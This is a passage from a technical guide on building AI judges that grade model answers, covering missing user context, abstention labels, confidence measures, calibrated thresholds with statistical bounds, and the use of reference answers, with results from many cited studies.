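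The team then asked each model to state its certainty from 1 to 100. GPT-4 stated high certainty, using a threshold of 80, on only 16% of the survey questions, and it was right on 80% of those (385 of 480). On the other 2,535, it was right 60% of the time. When GPT-4 received only the person's religion, it stated high certainty on just 10 questions, so its certainty reflected how much information it had. But GPT-3.5 was no more accurate on the survey questions when it stated high certainty, and Command R+ stated high certainty only twice.

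On 300 of the survey questions, the majority vote of three outside raters given the same descriptions was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4. A stronger judge would probably not help much if the description doesn't determine the person's preference.

A user's past choices can help a judge predict which answer they would prefer. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo play five invented users, then inferred a profile of each from some of its choices. Their fine-tuned reward model correctly predicted 53% of further choices with no profile, 64% with a profile inferred from two choices, 76% with one inferred from 32, and 80% with the profile that defined the user. Real people may be less consistent than one model playing a role.

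Some studies of more recent judges report far higher accuracy, but they measure something easier. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a judge with a written rubric for each user matched human raters on 97.5% of 2,830 pairs of answers. The raters used the same rubrics, and the answers in each pair differed greatly in quality, with average human scores of 0.97 and 0.12. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), a judge with a user profile agreed with the majority of human raters 90% of the time. Those raters were computer science students reading the same profile, not the users themselves.

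*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether AI judges could predict users' opinions. Researchers who had used a personalised research assistant said which parts of its output they liked. Four AI judges received the same papers and other context as these users, plus six examples, but predicted the users' satisfaction no better than a rule that always gave the most common answer.

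Judges may also reward an answer for looking personal. In an experiment in *APM* (2026), researchers told a model to act as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about them. A judge that also knew nothing about the user scored these answers 369% higher for personalisation than ordinary ones. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) found that several open models gave higher scores to answers with phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning", while human raters were almost indifferent to them.

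All five AI judges in that study also rated personalised answers higher than people did. People considered 55% of those answers no better than a generic one. The best judge's ratings correlated with human ratings at only about 0.37, but the human raters' own ratings correlated with one another at only 0.33 on average. The judge's low correlation is therefore partly due to disagreement among people, and the inflated scores are clearer evidence of a fault in the judges.

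If the user is real, the builder should look for the missing context in the earlier conversation before trying to predict it. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) compared models' answers to a user's last message with and without the messages before it. After weighting, an AI judge found a material difference in 45% of cases. A judge that receives only the last message may therefore penalise an answer for following an earlier instruction. If there is no earlier conversation, the builder has to choose among the four approaches below.

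### Grade for the most likely user

The simplest approach is to assume a typical user and tell the judge who that is. It needs only one verdict per answer, and it works well for a product with a narrow audience. A judge for a children's homework app can reasonably assume that a child is asking. In the coffee example, the person asking most likely has no relevant condition, so answer A wins 8 to 7.

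The risk comes from guessing wrongly. Let D(c) be the true lead of answer A over answer B for the real user c, and let J be the judge's estimate of that lead. If the judge assumes user g instead, then, as Pitis and colleagues show,

|D(c) − J(g)| ≤ |D(c) − J(c)| + |J(c) − J(g)|.

The first term on the right is the judge's error when it knows the user, and the second is the error from assuming the wrong user. Suppose the asker has high blood pressure, so the true lead is 2 − 8 = −6. The judge might estimate −5 if it knew this, but it assumes a healthy asker and estimates +1. Its total error is 7 points, with 6 from the wrong assumption and 1 from imperfect judgment, and a better judge could remove only that 1 point.

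Guessing the context from the text alone often adds little. When Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 guess a context for each of 1,000 real conversations, their reward model's agreement with the users' choices rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%. Agreement rose to 90.9% when GPT-4 could see which answer the user had chosen before it wrote the context. A judge could never have that information in practice, but the difference suggests how much the ordinary guesses missed.

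Guesses can also follow stereotypes. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) found that language models inferred users' gender and race from stereotypical topics, sometimes even after the user had stated otherwise. Zhang, Liu and August found that models inferred lasting traits from single requests, such as that a user "is learning French" because of one translation request. The team checked each inferred trait against the conversation and had the model revise those without enough support. In a trial with 250 traits, this raised the share that people accepted from 58% to more than 90%.

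Even when a judge isn't told who the user is, the answer may already rest on assumptions about them. Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how well GPT-4o's ordinary answers suited different kinds of user. The answers appeared to best suit Western users, people with middle or high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults. The evidence on income is weak because the AI ratings had a correlation of only 0.28 with human ratings. Still, a judge that relies on the same assumptions about the typical user as the answering model won't identify which users are poorly served.

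### Average over users

A benchmark that ranks models needs one number per model, and averaging scores across the kinds of user gives each kind some influence on that number. The average is the same weighted sum as in the refund example, with scores in place of correct and incorrect verdicts. In the coffee example, answer A averages 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8, and answer B averages 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 8 = 7.2. Answer B now wins, although it is worse for 80% of askers, because answer A scores only 2 for the other 20%.

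The result depends on the share of askers in each group, which the builder often doesn't know. If s is the share with high blood pressure, answer A averages 8 − 6s and answer B averages 7 + s. Answer B has the higher average only if s is greater than 1/7, or about 14%. If s is 10%, answer A has the higher average even though it scores 2 for one asker in ten. If such an answer could cause serious harm, the builder should also set a minimum score for every group.

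An average can also fail to reflect the preferences of almost any individual user. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranked models separately for 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. On average, the users' own rankings had a correlation of only 0.04 with the overall ranking under one method and 0.43 under another. The large difference between the methods suggests that some of the disagreement between personal and overall rankings is noise, since each personal ranking depends on one person's votes. Standard preference training similarly averages over users, without stating the weights it gives them.

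### Return a verdict for each kind of user

The judge can also report the scores separately instead of combining them. For the coffee question, it would return "answer B if the asker has high blood pressure, otherwise answer A by a small margin". With this conditional verdict, the judge doesn't have to guess who is asking or how common each group is. If the user's blood pressure status later becomes known, a program can select the right verdict without calling the judge again. Developers can also see which users a model serves badly, as in Kempermann and colleagues' results, which are broken down by user vulnerability.

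Nine follow-up questions with three possible answers each would create 3⁹, or 19,683, types of user. Most of these distinctions won't affect the verdict, so the builder should merge types that would get the same one. An AI judge tends to keep too many distinctions. In Zhang, Liu and August's study, each human rater marked about 20% of user traits as relevant to a request, while models marked 40–60%. Fine-tuning a small model on human labels raised its precision in identifying relevant traits from 27% to 61%.

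Detailed invented users can also lead the judge to grade a different question. If the invented coffee drinker wants a 500-word technical answer with scientific references, the judge will mark down a clear, short answer for lacking references that the real asker never requested. Malaviya and colleagues' method carries this risk because each invented user came with about nine answers, some about length, format or tone.

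The types should therefore describe facts that affect whether the answer is good, such as a health condition, and leave out preferences the user could easily have stated. Where possible, they should also come from evidence about real users. *Beyond a Single Judge* (2026), which evaluates AI-generated user interfaces, bases each simulated user on documented evidence instead of just a label. The builder can check that the judge is using the types by including pairs like the pizza essays, where the better answer should change with the user.

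### Reward an answer that asks or covers the cases

The last approach makes the answering model responsible for handling the missing context. If the right answer depends on the user's health, for example, a good response can ask about it or explain what applies in each case. The judge then needs to know only which facts matter, not what they are for this user.

Judges that see only the first response may undervalue clarifying questions. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024) argues that human raters can do the same and may find even a wrong attempt more helpful than a question. Some judge prompts include instructions meant to correct for this. In the Arena-Hard benchmark's prompt, reprinted in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the judge is told that asking is better than assuming whenever a request has "any ambiguity".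 But almost any request has some ambiguity, so this rule can reward needless questions.

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) scores a clarifying question by the share of simulated users who end up with the right answer. Each simulated user has a different interpretation of the request, replies to the question accordingly, and then gets an answer from the model. A direct answer's score is the share of those users for whom it is right, and it wins ties because it saves the user a step.

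Suppose five people ask about coffee, and one has high blood pressure. A direct answer for healthy adults is right for four of them, so it scores 0.8. Asking "Do you have high blood pressure?" leads to the right answer for all five and scores 1. Asking "How do you take your coffee?" doesn't help the person with high blood pressure, so it scores 0.8 and loses the tie to the direct answer. A response that covers both cases also scores 1, and it beats the question about blood pressure because nobody has to reply.

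The team used this scoring to train three small models on factual questions. Compared with standard preference labels, it raised F1 by 4 to 5 points and made the models about 3 points more accurate at deciding when to ask a clarifying question. The simulated users knew the answer they wanted and always cooperated, whereas a real user might ignore the question or leave.

Another method gives credit for the amount of information the reply provides. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) compares how likely a fixed model considers the correct answer with and without the user's reply:

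information gain = log [P(correct answer, with reply) / P(correct answer, without reply)].

If the reply raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the gain is log 1.8, or 0.59. If the probability stays the same, the gain is 0. Both methods need a correct answer for each kind of user, so they suit training and benchmarks better than live monitoring.

A written rubric can apply the same principle without simulated users. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) separates essential questions from useful but optional ones before grading begins. A model can't make up for a missing essential question by asking several optional ones, and only responses that avoid unnecessary questions can earn top marks. A good question earns credit even if the patient can't answer it. The judge marks the item as not applicable only if the task neither allows questions nor asks the model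 to identify missing information.

An answer can also cover too many cases. A coffee answer with advice for ten medical conditions may be safe but useless, and judges that favour long answers could reward it anyway. The rubric should therefore give credit only for cases that change the advice. It should also distinguish models that ask for missing context from those that could have asked but didn't. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models recognise ambiguous questions but rarely ask for clarification. Its judge records separately whether a response answers, refuses or asks, so a response that gives a provisional answer and then asks a question gets credit for both.

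## Let the judge abstain, and set the threshold

Even after the builder has recovered the missing context, a judge will face answers it can't grade reliably. The builder needs to give it a way to report this and set a rule for which verdicts to accept.

### Give missing evidence its own label

Anthropic recommends letting a judge return "Unknown" and grading each dimension of a rubric in a separate call. If the purchase date is missing, the judge can then return "Unknown" for the refund item and still grade the politeness item as usual.

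"Unknown" should never share a score with a real grade. Hong and Yoon (2026), in *When Models Choose the Question*, had language models discuss a philosophical novel for children. Most participants had instructions to lean towards one extreme of a value, and one had none. An AI judge rated that participant's position from 1 (clear deficiency) to 5 (clear excess), with 3 meaning "balanced, mixed, or insufficient evidence". It gave a 3 in 855 of 864 cases.

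Hong and Yoon interpret this as neutrality. But a participant would get a 3 either for weighing both extremes or for never mentioning the value. Half the scores came from discussions in which the judge rated three values at once, so some of those values may hardly have come up. A separate label for insufficient evidence would have shown how often that happened.

A "not enough information" label alone doesn't show why a verdict is missing. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) traced abstentions to their source. Their judge, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, read a claim and up to eight passages, then returned "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" or "not enough information". Software then checked the verdict against four rules and changed it to "not enough information" if it broke any of them.

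In a test with small collections of relevant passages, 34 claims with a reference label of "supported" or "refuted" ended up as "not enough information". The judge had received all the reference evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15 of those 33, and a rule overrode its verdict on the other 18.

One rule accounted for 8 of the 18 overrides, and 7 of the verdicts it discarded were right. It sent claims about what somebody had said to a second model call for review. It detected these claims by words such as "said" or "declared", so it also flagged "35% of revenue goes to states", because the software took "states" for a verb. In five other cases, the judge concluded in its reasoning that the claim was refuted but wrote "supported" in the verdict field. A rule detected the contradiction but could only abstain. Taking the verdict from the judge's assessments of the passages would have been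 right all five times.

The judge's own abstentions seem to reflect a stricter standard of proof than the human annotators used. In some cases, it abstained rather than divide two stated counts to check a percentage. Listing the permitted inferences in the prompt might help in these cases. This explanation is tentative because an AI model proposed the categories after the results were in, but the split between 15 and 18 comes directly from the saved replies.

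The split also depends on the judge. When ten models read identical evidence, they produced 476 such abstentions, of which rules caused only 85. A builder can find the split for a particular judge only if the records keep these events apart:

| Event | What to store |
|---|---|
| The judge reports that a necessary fact is missing | "Insufficient evidence" and the name of the fact |
| The judge's confidence is below the threshold | The verdict, the confidence and "below threshold" |
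| A rule overrides the verdict | The original verdict and the name of the rule |
| The software cannot read the judge's reply | "Software error" |

Keeping the original verdicts lets the builder count how many right and wrong verdicts each rule changes to abstentions. Across all 293 claims in the small-collection test, the rules removed 10 right verdicts and turned 5 wrong ones into warranted abstentions, so the judge would have scored slightly better without the rules.

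### When abstaining costs less than a verdict

Let p be the probability that the judge's verdict is right, L the cost of a wrong verdict, and c the cost of sending the answer to a human reviewer. Giving the verdict has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L, and abstaining costs c. The judge should therefore give a verdict only if

(1 − p) × L < c, which means p > 1 − c/L.

If a wrong verdict counts as a loss of 1 and a review as a loss of 0.2, the confidence threshold for giving a verdict is 80%. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits this reject rule to Chow (1970).

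Suppose a judge grades 1,000 replies and its confidence is accurate. That confidence is 95% for 600 verdicts, 85% for another 200 and 70% for the remaining 200.

| Threshold | Verdicts given | Expected errors | Cost of errors | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 120 | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| 80% | 800 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| 90% | 600 | 30 | 30 | 80 | 110 |

The 80% threshold is the cheapest. With it, 60 of the 800 accepted verdicts are wrong. This 7.5% error rate is well below 20% because the threshold is the lowest confidence at which the judge may give a verdict, and most verdicts are well above it. A builder who wants a 5% error rate therefore shouldn't just set the threshold at 95%.

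When the two kinds of error have different losses, each verdict needs its own threshold. Suppose the loss is 5 for wrongly approving a reply, 1 for wrongly rejecting one, and still 0.2 for a review. The judge should return "correct" only if the reply has more than a 96% chance of being correct, and "incorrect" only if that chance is below 20%. Otherwise, it should abstain.

The rule also assumes the reviewer is always right. If reviewers make mistakes 5% of the time, the expected loss from a review is 0.25 and the threshold falls to 75%. A reviewer who can't see the purchase date either may do no better than the judge, so the builder has to send the case to someone who can see the order record.

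### Three sources of confidence

The first source is the **token probability**, the probability the model assigns to the word it gives as its verdict. If the model assigns 0.93 to "correct" and 0.07 to "incorrect", its confidence is 93%. According to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), these probabilities are well calibrated on multiple-choice and yes/no questions, but most deployed models don't expose them.

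Token probabilities can also fail in judging. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) report that these probabilities rise above 0.999 when the judge has to reply in a structured data format, which leaves almost no variation for setting a threshold. On three Qwen3.5 models, the probabilities tended to be higher for wrong verdicts than for right ones.

**Repeated sampling** runs the judge several times and uses the share of runs that agree as a confidence score. It works with any model, but it takes several times the compute and misses errors that the judge makes every time. In Mohammadi's support-desk test, a majority vote of three runs did not help the judge catch invented promises.

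**Stated confidence** is the number a judge gives when asked how sure it is. It takes little compute and is always available, but *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes the earlier evidence as mixed, since models are often overconfident or keep returning the same round numbers.

Calibration error and AUROC are two measures for comparing these sources. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

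The table combines results from two studies of judges that choose the better of two answers. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B on conversations from Chatbot Arena.

| Judge | Source of confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Token probability | 0.217 | 0.642 |
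| GPT-4 Turbo | Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Simulated annotators | 0.095 | 0.723 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Token probability | 0.138 | 0.735 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Stated confidence | 0.073 | 0.472 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Average over both orders | 0.112 | 0.736 |

Llama's stated confidence has the lowest calibration error of its three sources, but it doesn't separate right verdicts from wrong ones. The judge that reported 70% confidence on every refund reply had the same problem. In all 12 combinations of judge and benchmark in *SCOPE*, the AUROC of stated confidence was between 0.45 and 0.50. A builder should give AUROC priority over calibration error, because calibration data can correct confidence that is too high or too low but can't fix a poor ranking.

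Jung and colleagues propose a method called "simulated annotators." The judge grades each pair five times, each time with a prompt that includes five example choices by a different human annotator, and the method averages the five probabilities. Most of the benefit seems to come from varying the prompts, not from imitating real people, because the AUROC still reached 0.705 when the researchers replaced the annotators' choices with random ones.

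The last row of the table averages over the two possible orders of the answers. Suppose the judge gives answer A a 95% chance of being better when A comes first, but only 35% when it comes second. The average is 65%, so the judge's near certainty in the first case came mostly from a preference for the first position. *SCOPE* converts this average into an entropy score, which is highest at 50%. The conversion doesn't change how the pairs rank in confidence. The method needs only two calls per pair, but also access to token probabilities.

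Another option is to estimate confidence from the judge's reasoning. Qi and colleagues break each evaluation into smaller checks and measure, among other things, whether those checks agree with the final verdict. On the Qwen3.5 models, this method had an AUROC of 0.56–0.70, compared with 0.32–0.49 for token probabilities. On GPT-5.4-mini, its AUROC was 0.66–0.80.

No source is best in every case. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons reached conflicting conclusions, and finds that the best source can change with how the sources are compared, even for the same answers. The builder should therefore compare the available sources on the judge's own task.

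### Apply the threshold in code

Writing the threshold into the prompt, for example "abstain if you are less than 75% sure", may not control how often a model abstains. Moon tested such instructions on 12 versions of small open models, using 500 short factual questions. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points.

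The models responded to the wording but hardly at all to the number. In eight other open models of up to 32 billion parameters, the same increase in the threshold changed abstention by −0.6 to +4.8 points. The 12 small models also barely responded when the prompt included the probability that their answer was correct, so poor estimates of their own accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

These figures come from models answering questions, so they don't carry over directly to judges grading answers. They are still a reason to have the judge report a verdict and a confidence, and to have a program compare that confidence with the threshold. In Moon's experiment, such a program let through 46% of answers at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. Because of the jump from 20% to 91%, a builder who adds an "Unknown" option should also check that the judge doesn't use it for answers it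 could have graded.

### Calibrate the threshold

Suppose the shop wants at most 5% of accepted verdicts to be wrong. The builder can choose the threshold in four steps:

1. Collect a calibration set from the same stream of replies that the judge will grade. People establish the correct verdicts with full information, including the order record and the policy. If they lack the purchase date too, the calibration measures only how often the judge agrees with their guesses.
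2. Run the judge on every example exactly as it will run in use, and save each verdict with its confidence.
3. For each candidate threshold, count the accepted verdicts, m, and the errors among them, w.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate at each threshold, and choose the lowest threshold whose bound is 5% or less.

The bound is necessary because w/m could be low by luck. The Clopper-Pearson method finds the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the data. The 95% upper bound, U, is the error rate at which w or fewer errors would occur only 5% of the time:

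P(Binomial(m, U) ≤ w) = 0.05.

Statistics software can calculate U as the 95% quantile of a beta distribution with parameters w + 1 and m − w.

The simplest case is a calibration set without errors. If the true error rate is U, the probability of m right verdicts in a row is (1 − U)^m. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

U = 1 − 0.05^(1/m).

The builder needs 59 accepted verdicts without an error to certify an error rate of at most 5%, because the bound is 5.03% with 58 and 4.95% with 59. One error raises the requirement to 93 accepted verdicts, two to 124 and three to 153. Certifying an error rate of at most 1% takes 299 accepted verdicts without an error. These numbers exclude abstentions, so a judge that abstains half the time needs about twice as many examples.

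Suppose the calibration set has 500 support replies and the builder considers three thresholds.

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 160 | 2 | 1.3% | 3.9% |
| 90% | 240 | 6 | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| 80% | 340 | 17 | 5.0% | 7.4% |

The observed error rate would permit the 80% threshold, but its bound is well above 5%. The 90% threshold passes, with coverage of 48%.

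Each bound has a 5% chance of being too low, so a builder who tests 100 thresholds and picks the most generous one that passes is likely to pick one that passed by chance. The Bonferroni correction addresses this by dividing the 5% by the number of thresholds. With three thresholds, each bound may have only a 1.67% chance of being too low. The bound for the 90% threshold then rises to 5.6% and fails, while the bound for the 95% threshold rises to 4.8% and passes, so coverage drops to 32%. With 100 thresholds, even a calibration set without errors would need 149 accepted verdicts instead of 59.

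Jung and colleagues use a less conservative correction called fixed-sequence testing. The builder tests the thresholds from strictest to loosest, each at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can choose a threshold whose true error rate is above the target only if it wrongly passes the first such threshold it tests, which happens at most 5% of the time. In the example, 95% and 90% pass and 80% fails, so the builder can keep the 90% threshold without a further correction.

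The strictest threshold must still accept enough verdicts. If the sequence starts at 99.9% and only 20 verdicts qualify, the upper bound on the error rate is 13.9% even if all 20 are correct, and the procedure stops immediately. The builder can choose the starting point by looking at how many verdicts each threshold accepts, but not at how many of them are wrong.

Fixed-sequence testing works for a single threshold because candidate thresholds have a natural order. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah and colleagues) adds web search as a second stage with its own threshold and searches over all pairs of thresholds. Its proof covers a pair fixed in advance, so a builder who searches for the pair needs a Bonferroni correction to get the formal guarantee. The paper reports a corrected version separately. In its tests, error rates stayed at or below the target even without the correction.

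### What the guarantees deliver

Jung and colleagues combined this calibration with a cascade of three judges, each with its own confidence threshold. Mistral-7B grades first. If its confidence is below its threshold, the case goes to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and then to GPT-4 Turbo if GPT-3.5 Turbo's confidence is also too low. If GPT-4 Turbo's confidence is too low as well, the system abstains. The total permitted failure probability was 10%, split equally among the judges. The researchers ran the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data, with 500 calibration examples in each, and counted the splits in which agreement with people reached the target.

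| Method | Summaries, target 90%: coverage / target reached | Chat, target 85%: coverage / target reached |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo without abstention | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, threshold equal to the target | 89.6% / 42.0% | 95.2% / 0.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, threshold from observed error rate | 57.7% / 47.5% | 60.9% / 54.4% |
| Cascade with upper bound | 55.7% / 90.8% | 63.2% / 91.0% |

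A threshold chosen from the observed error rate missed the target about half the time. Using the upper bound instead fixed this with almost no loss of coverage. In the chat test, the cascade sent only 17.5% of the graded cases to GPT-4 Turbo.

The more elaborate confidence measure was harder to justify. Using five simulated annotators instead of one raised coverage only from 60.9% to 63.2%, but it raised the cascade's cost from 0.66 to 2.8 times that of running GPT-4 once on every pair.

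The guarantee covers agreement with human labels, which can be wrong. In one of the study's examples, a user asks who Nikola Tesla was. One answer is only "A great electrical engineer". The other is longer but refers to Tesla as "she" throughout. The judge and all the human annotators preferred the longer answer, so this counts as a success.

*SCOPE* offers a weaker guarantee that needs less data. Its rule accepts a threshold if

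(w + 1) / m ≤ α,

where α is the target error rate. In effect, it adds one imaginary error to the count. (The paper writes this as a sum that must be −1 or less, in which each right verdict counts −α and each wrong one 1 − α.) For a target of 5%, 20 accepted verdicts without an error are enough, compared with 59 under Clopper-Pearson.

The *SCOPE* guarantee holds on average over many possible calibration sets, so a particular set may produce a threshold with an error rate above the target. The Clopper-Pearson bound limits how often that happens, which makes it more useful to a company that calibrates once and then relies on the threshold for months.

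Badshah and colleagues tested the *SCOPE* rule on three benchmarks with 2,000 pairs each, using half of each for calibration. With a target error rate of 10%, average error rates were between 9.7% and 9.9%. Since the averages are close to the limit, many of the 1,000 splits probably exceeded it. Without abstention, Llama 3.1 70B made errors on 13–25% of pairs. With *SCOPE*, it gave verdicts on 54% of pairs from MT-Bench, 94% from RewardBench and 58% from Chatbot Arena. Qwen2.5-7B gave verdicts on 25%, 59% and 43%, respectively.

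A strict target can leave the judge grading very few cases. When Badshah and colleagues lowered the target to 5% on MT-Bench, coverage fell to 7% for Llama and 2% for Qwen. The guarantee holds for a weak judge too, but only because the judge abstains on nearly everything.

### A confident judge may still lack context

None of these methods checks whether the judge has the information it needs. If the prompt leaves out the policy on opened headphones, a judge that sees they were bought 22 days ago may return "correct" with 97% confidence, even if the customer has opened the box.

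In Jung and colleagues' study, the system's abstentions mostly reflected how debatable a choice was, not whether context was missing. On pairs it graded, an average of 90% of human annotators agreed with the majority, compared with 82% on pairs where it abstained. Such a confidence measure is useful, but if nothing in the input indicates that a policy is missing, there is no reason for the judge's confidence to drop.

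Related material can even make a judge more decisive when the evidence is insufficient. Pavlíček and colleagues repeated their test with all of Wikipedia in place of the small collections. Of the 65 claims whose correct label was "not enough information", the judge labeled 49 correctly with the small collections and 14 with Wikipedia. For 39 of the 65 claims, the small collection had nothing on the subject, while Wikipedia could supply pages on it. Of the judge's 51 errors with Wikipedia, 48 were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted". Some of those 48 verdicts may be right, since Wikipedia could contain evidence that the annotators missed.

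Calibration does account for invisible gaps, provided they are as common in the calibration set as in use. Suppose 2% of accepted verdicts in the calibration set lack the policy and half of those are wrong, while 2% of the others are wrong. The overall error rate is

0.98 × 2% + 0.02 × 50% = 3.0%.

Then a software update drops the policy from 20% of prompts. The error rate becomes

0.80 × 2% + 0.20 × 50% = 11.6%.

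The judge is as confident as before and coverage hasn't changed, so the builder has no sign that the 5% guarantee no longer holds. It fails because it assumes that calibration cases and later cases come from the same source. Badshah and colleagues say that any change to the task, the graded model or the judge requires a new calibration. A change in what the prompt contains should require one too.

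Evidence is mixed on whether thresholds still work after such changes. When Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from one group of models and tested on answers from another, the cascade still reached its target in more than 90% of runs. But that test changed which models wrote the answers, not the information available to the judge. Moon calibrated a 75% threshold on one set of trivia questions and applied it to a set with many obscure subjects. The threshold let through so many wrong answers that abstaining on every question would have scored better. When Moon calibrated on the second set and tested on the first, the threshold was too cautious instead.

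One remedy is to check for sufficient context separately, before looking at confidence. Code can confirm that the prompt includes the policy, the purchase date and the full reply. For documents, the builder can use Joren and colleagues' check. If something is missing, the judge's verdict counts only if it is determinate. Otherwise the system abstains, even at 97% confidence. These checks need testing too, because a crude one can discard good verdicts, as the rule that misread "states" did.

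The other remedy is to calibrate each type of gap separately. The builder sorts the calibration set into groups and sets a threshold for each. The groups might be complete prompts, prompts without the policy, prompts with shortened text and prompts without the agent's steps. The overall error rate is a weighted average of the groups' error rates, so if every group stays below 5%, the total does too, however common each gap becomes. Jung and colleagues use the same argument to extend their guarantee from single judges to the cascade.

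In the example, half of the judge's confident verdicts are wrong when the policy is missing. If stricter thresholds don't help, no threshold for that group will pass, and the judge will abstain on every case in it. After the software update, the error rate then stays at 2%, while coverage suddenly falls by about a fifth. The builder can see that drop, whereas a rise in errors would have gone unnoticed.

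Separate thresholds need more data. To have 95% confidence in four groups at once, the builder can allow each a failure probability of 1.25%. Each group then needs 86 accepted verdicts with no errors. Rare gaps may not have that many examples. The builder can create more by deleting the policy or the date from complete cases with known verdicts, although cases that lack context in practice may differ from complete ones. For a group with too few examples, the safe default is to abstain.

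Both remedies work only for gaps that the software can detect. If nobody knows that the policy has an exclusion for opened headphones, the software will treat a prompt without it as complete. To catch such cases, people with access to the full records have to check a random sample of the accepted verdicts, including the most confident ones.

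## Look up missing facts before abstaining

When an AI judge abstains, the answer goes ungraded or a person has to grade it. If the missing fact is public, such as who voiced a cartoon character, the judge can search the web first and abstain only if the search doesn't settle the question.

### What a judge relies on without a reference answer

Without a reference answer, a judge may accept any answer that sounds plausible if its training and prompt don't cover the fact. *SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025) describes a case in which a model said that Erica Campbell sang the theme song of the sitcom *Half & Half*. The singer was Melonie Daniels, but judges without search accepted the answer.

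Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) measured how much a reference answer helps judges grade in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*. Their 755 questions are about perovskite solar cells, and many require figures such as a median across a group of published devices. The researchers used code to compute the correct answers from 45,441 device records. Six systems produced 4,530 answers, 20.4% of which were right. Three judges graded the full set of answers under three conditions. The table shows how often each judge was right, with Cohen's kappa in brackets.

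| Judge | With reference answer | With retrieved passages | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.4% (0.98) | 86.1% (0.58) | 84.9% (0.56) |
| Qwen3-14B | 88.4% (0.67) | 67.7% (0.23) | 55.2% (0.09) |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.0% (0.62) | 70.5% (0.25) | 49.2% (0.11) |

Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

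Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which matters here because a judge that rejected every answer would be right 79.6% of the time. With neither aid, Claude Opus accepted 23.0% of answers, so chance agreement is 0.230 × 0.204 + 0.770 × 0.796, or 0.66. Observed agreement was 0.849, so kappa is (0.849 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66), or 0.56, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

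The passages barely helped Claude Opus. It received at most eight, all retrieved by the system it was grading, which isn't enough to calculate a median over hundreds of papers. Even on questions about a single paper, it accepted 30% of wrong answers with the passages and 35% without them. A paper may report several cells, so an efficiency of 16.5% can appear in the text but belong to a different cell from the one in the question.

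With the passages, Claude Opus rejected a third of the right answers and accepted 9% of the wrong ones. These errors nearly cancelled out, so its overall pass rate of 20.8% was almost exactly the true rate. With neither aid, both small judges gave first place to a system that answered from memory, although only 4.2% of its answers were right.

Consistency is a poor guide to accuracy. When Claude Opus graded 300 answers a second time without a reference, it repeated 97.3% of its verdicts but got only 85% right. Ratings on a scale can be much less stable. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su et al., 2025), 12 open models rated the same responses ten times each with random sampling, and roughly 40–80% of ratings, depending on the model, matched the response's most common score. These ratings measured general quality rather than factual accuracy. Turning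 off random sampling would make them repeatable, but not necessarily right.

### When the judge and its context disagree

Supplying a reference answer doesn't guarantee that the judge will use it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade against the reference they received. Each question came with two answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement. A judge that followed its instructions would accept whichever answer matched the reference it received.

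On science questions whose reference answers were swapped for randomly chosen ones, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Judges often rejected answers that plainly matched the reference they were given. Qwen3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, but a version that reasons before answering fell only from 99.0% to 85.2%. GPT-5 fell from 97.6% to 95.3%. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement matched what the judge would have answered. The judges could therefore do the task, but they put their own knowledge ahead of the reference.

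Changing GPT-4o's prompt did not solve the problem. A more direct instruction reduced the drop on these questions from 49 to 34 points, while asking for step-by-step reasoning increased it to 66. A judge that overrides a false reference may sometimes reach the true answer, but it is not grading by the builder's standard. This matters most when the reference contains a local rule, such as a shop's unusually long return period. A builder can test whether a judge follows the reference by swapping the reference in a few cases and checking that the verdict changes.

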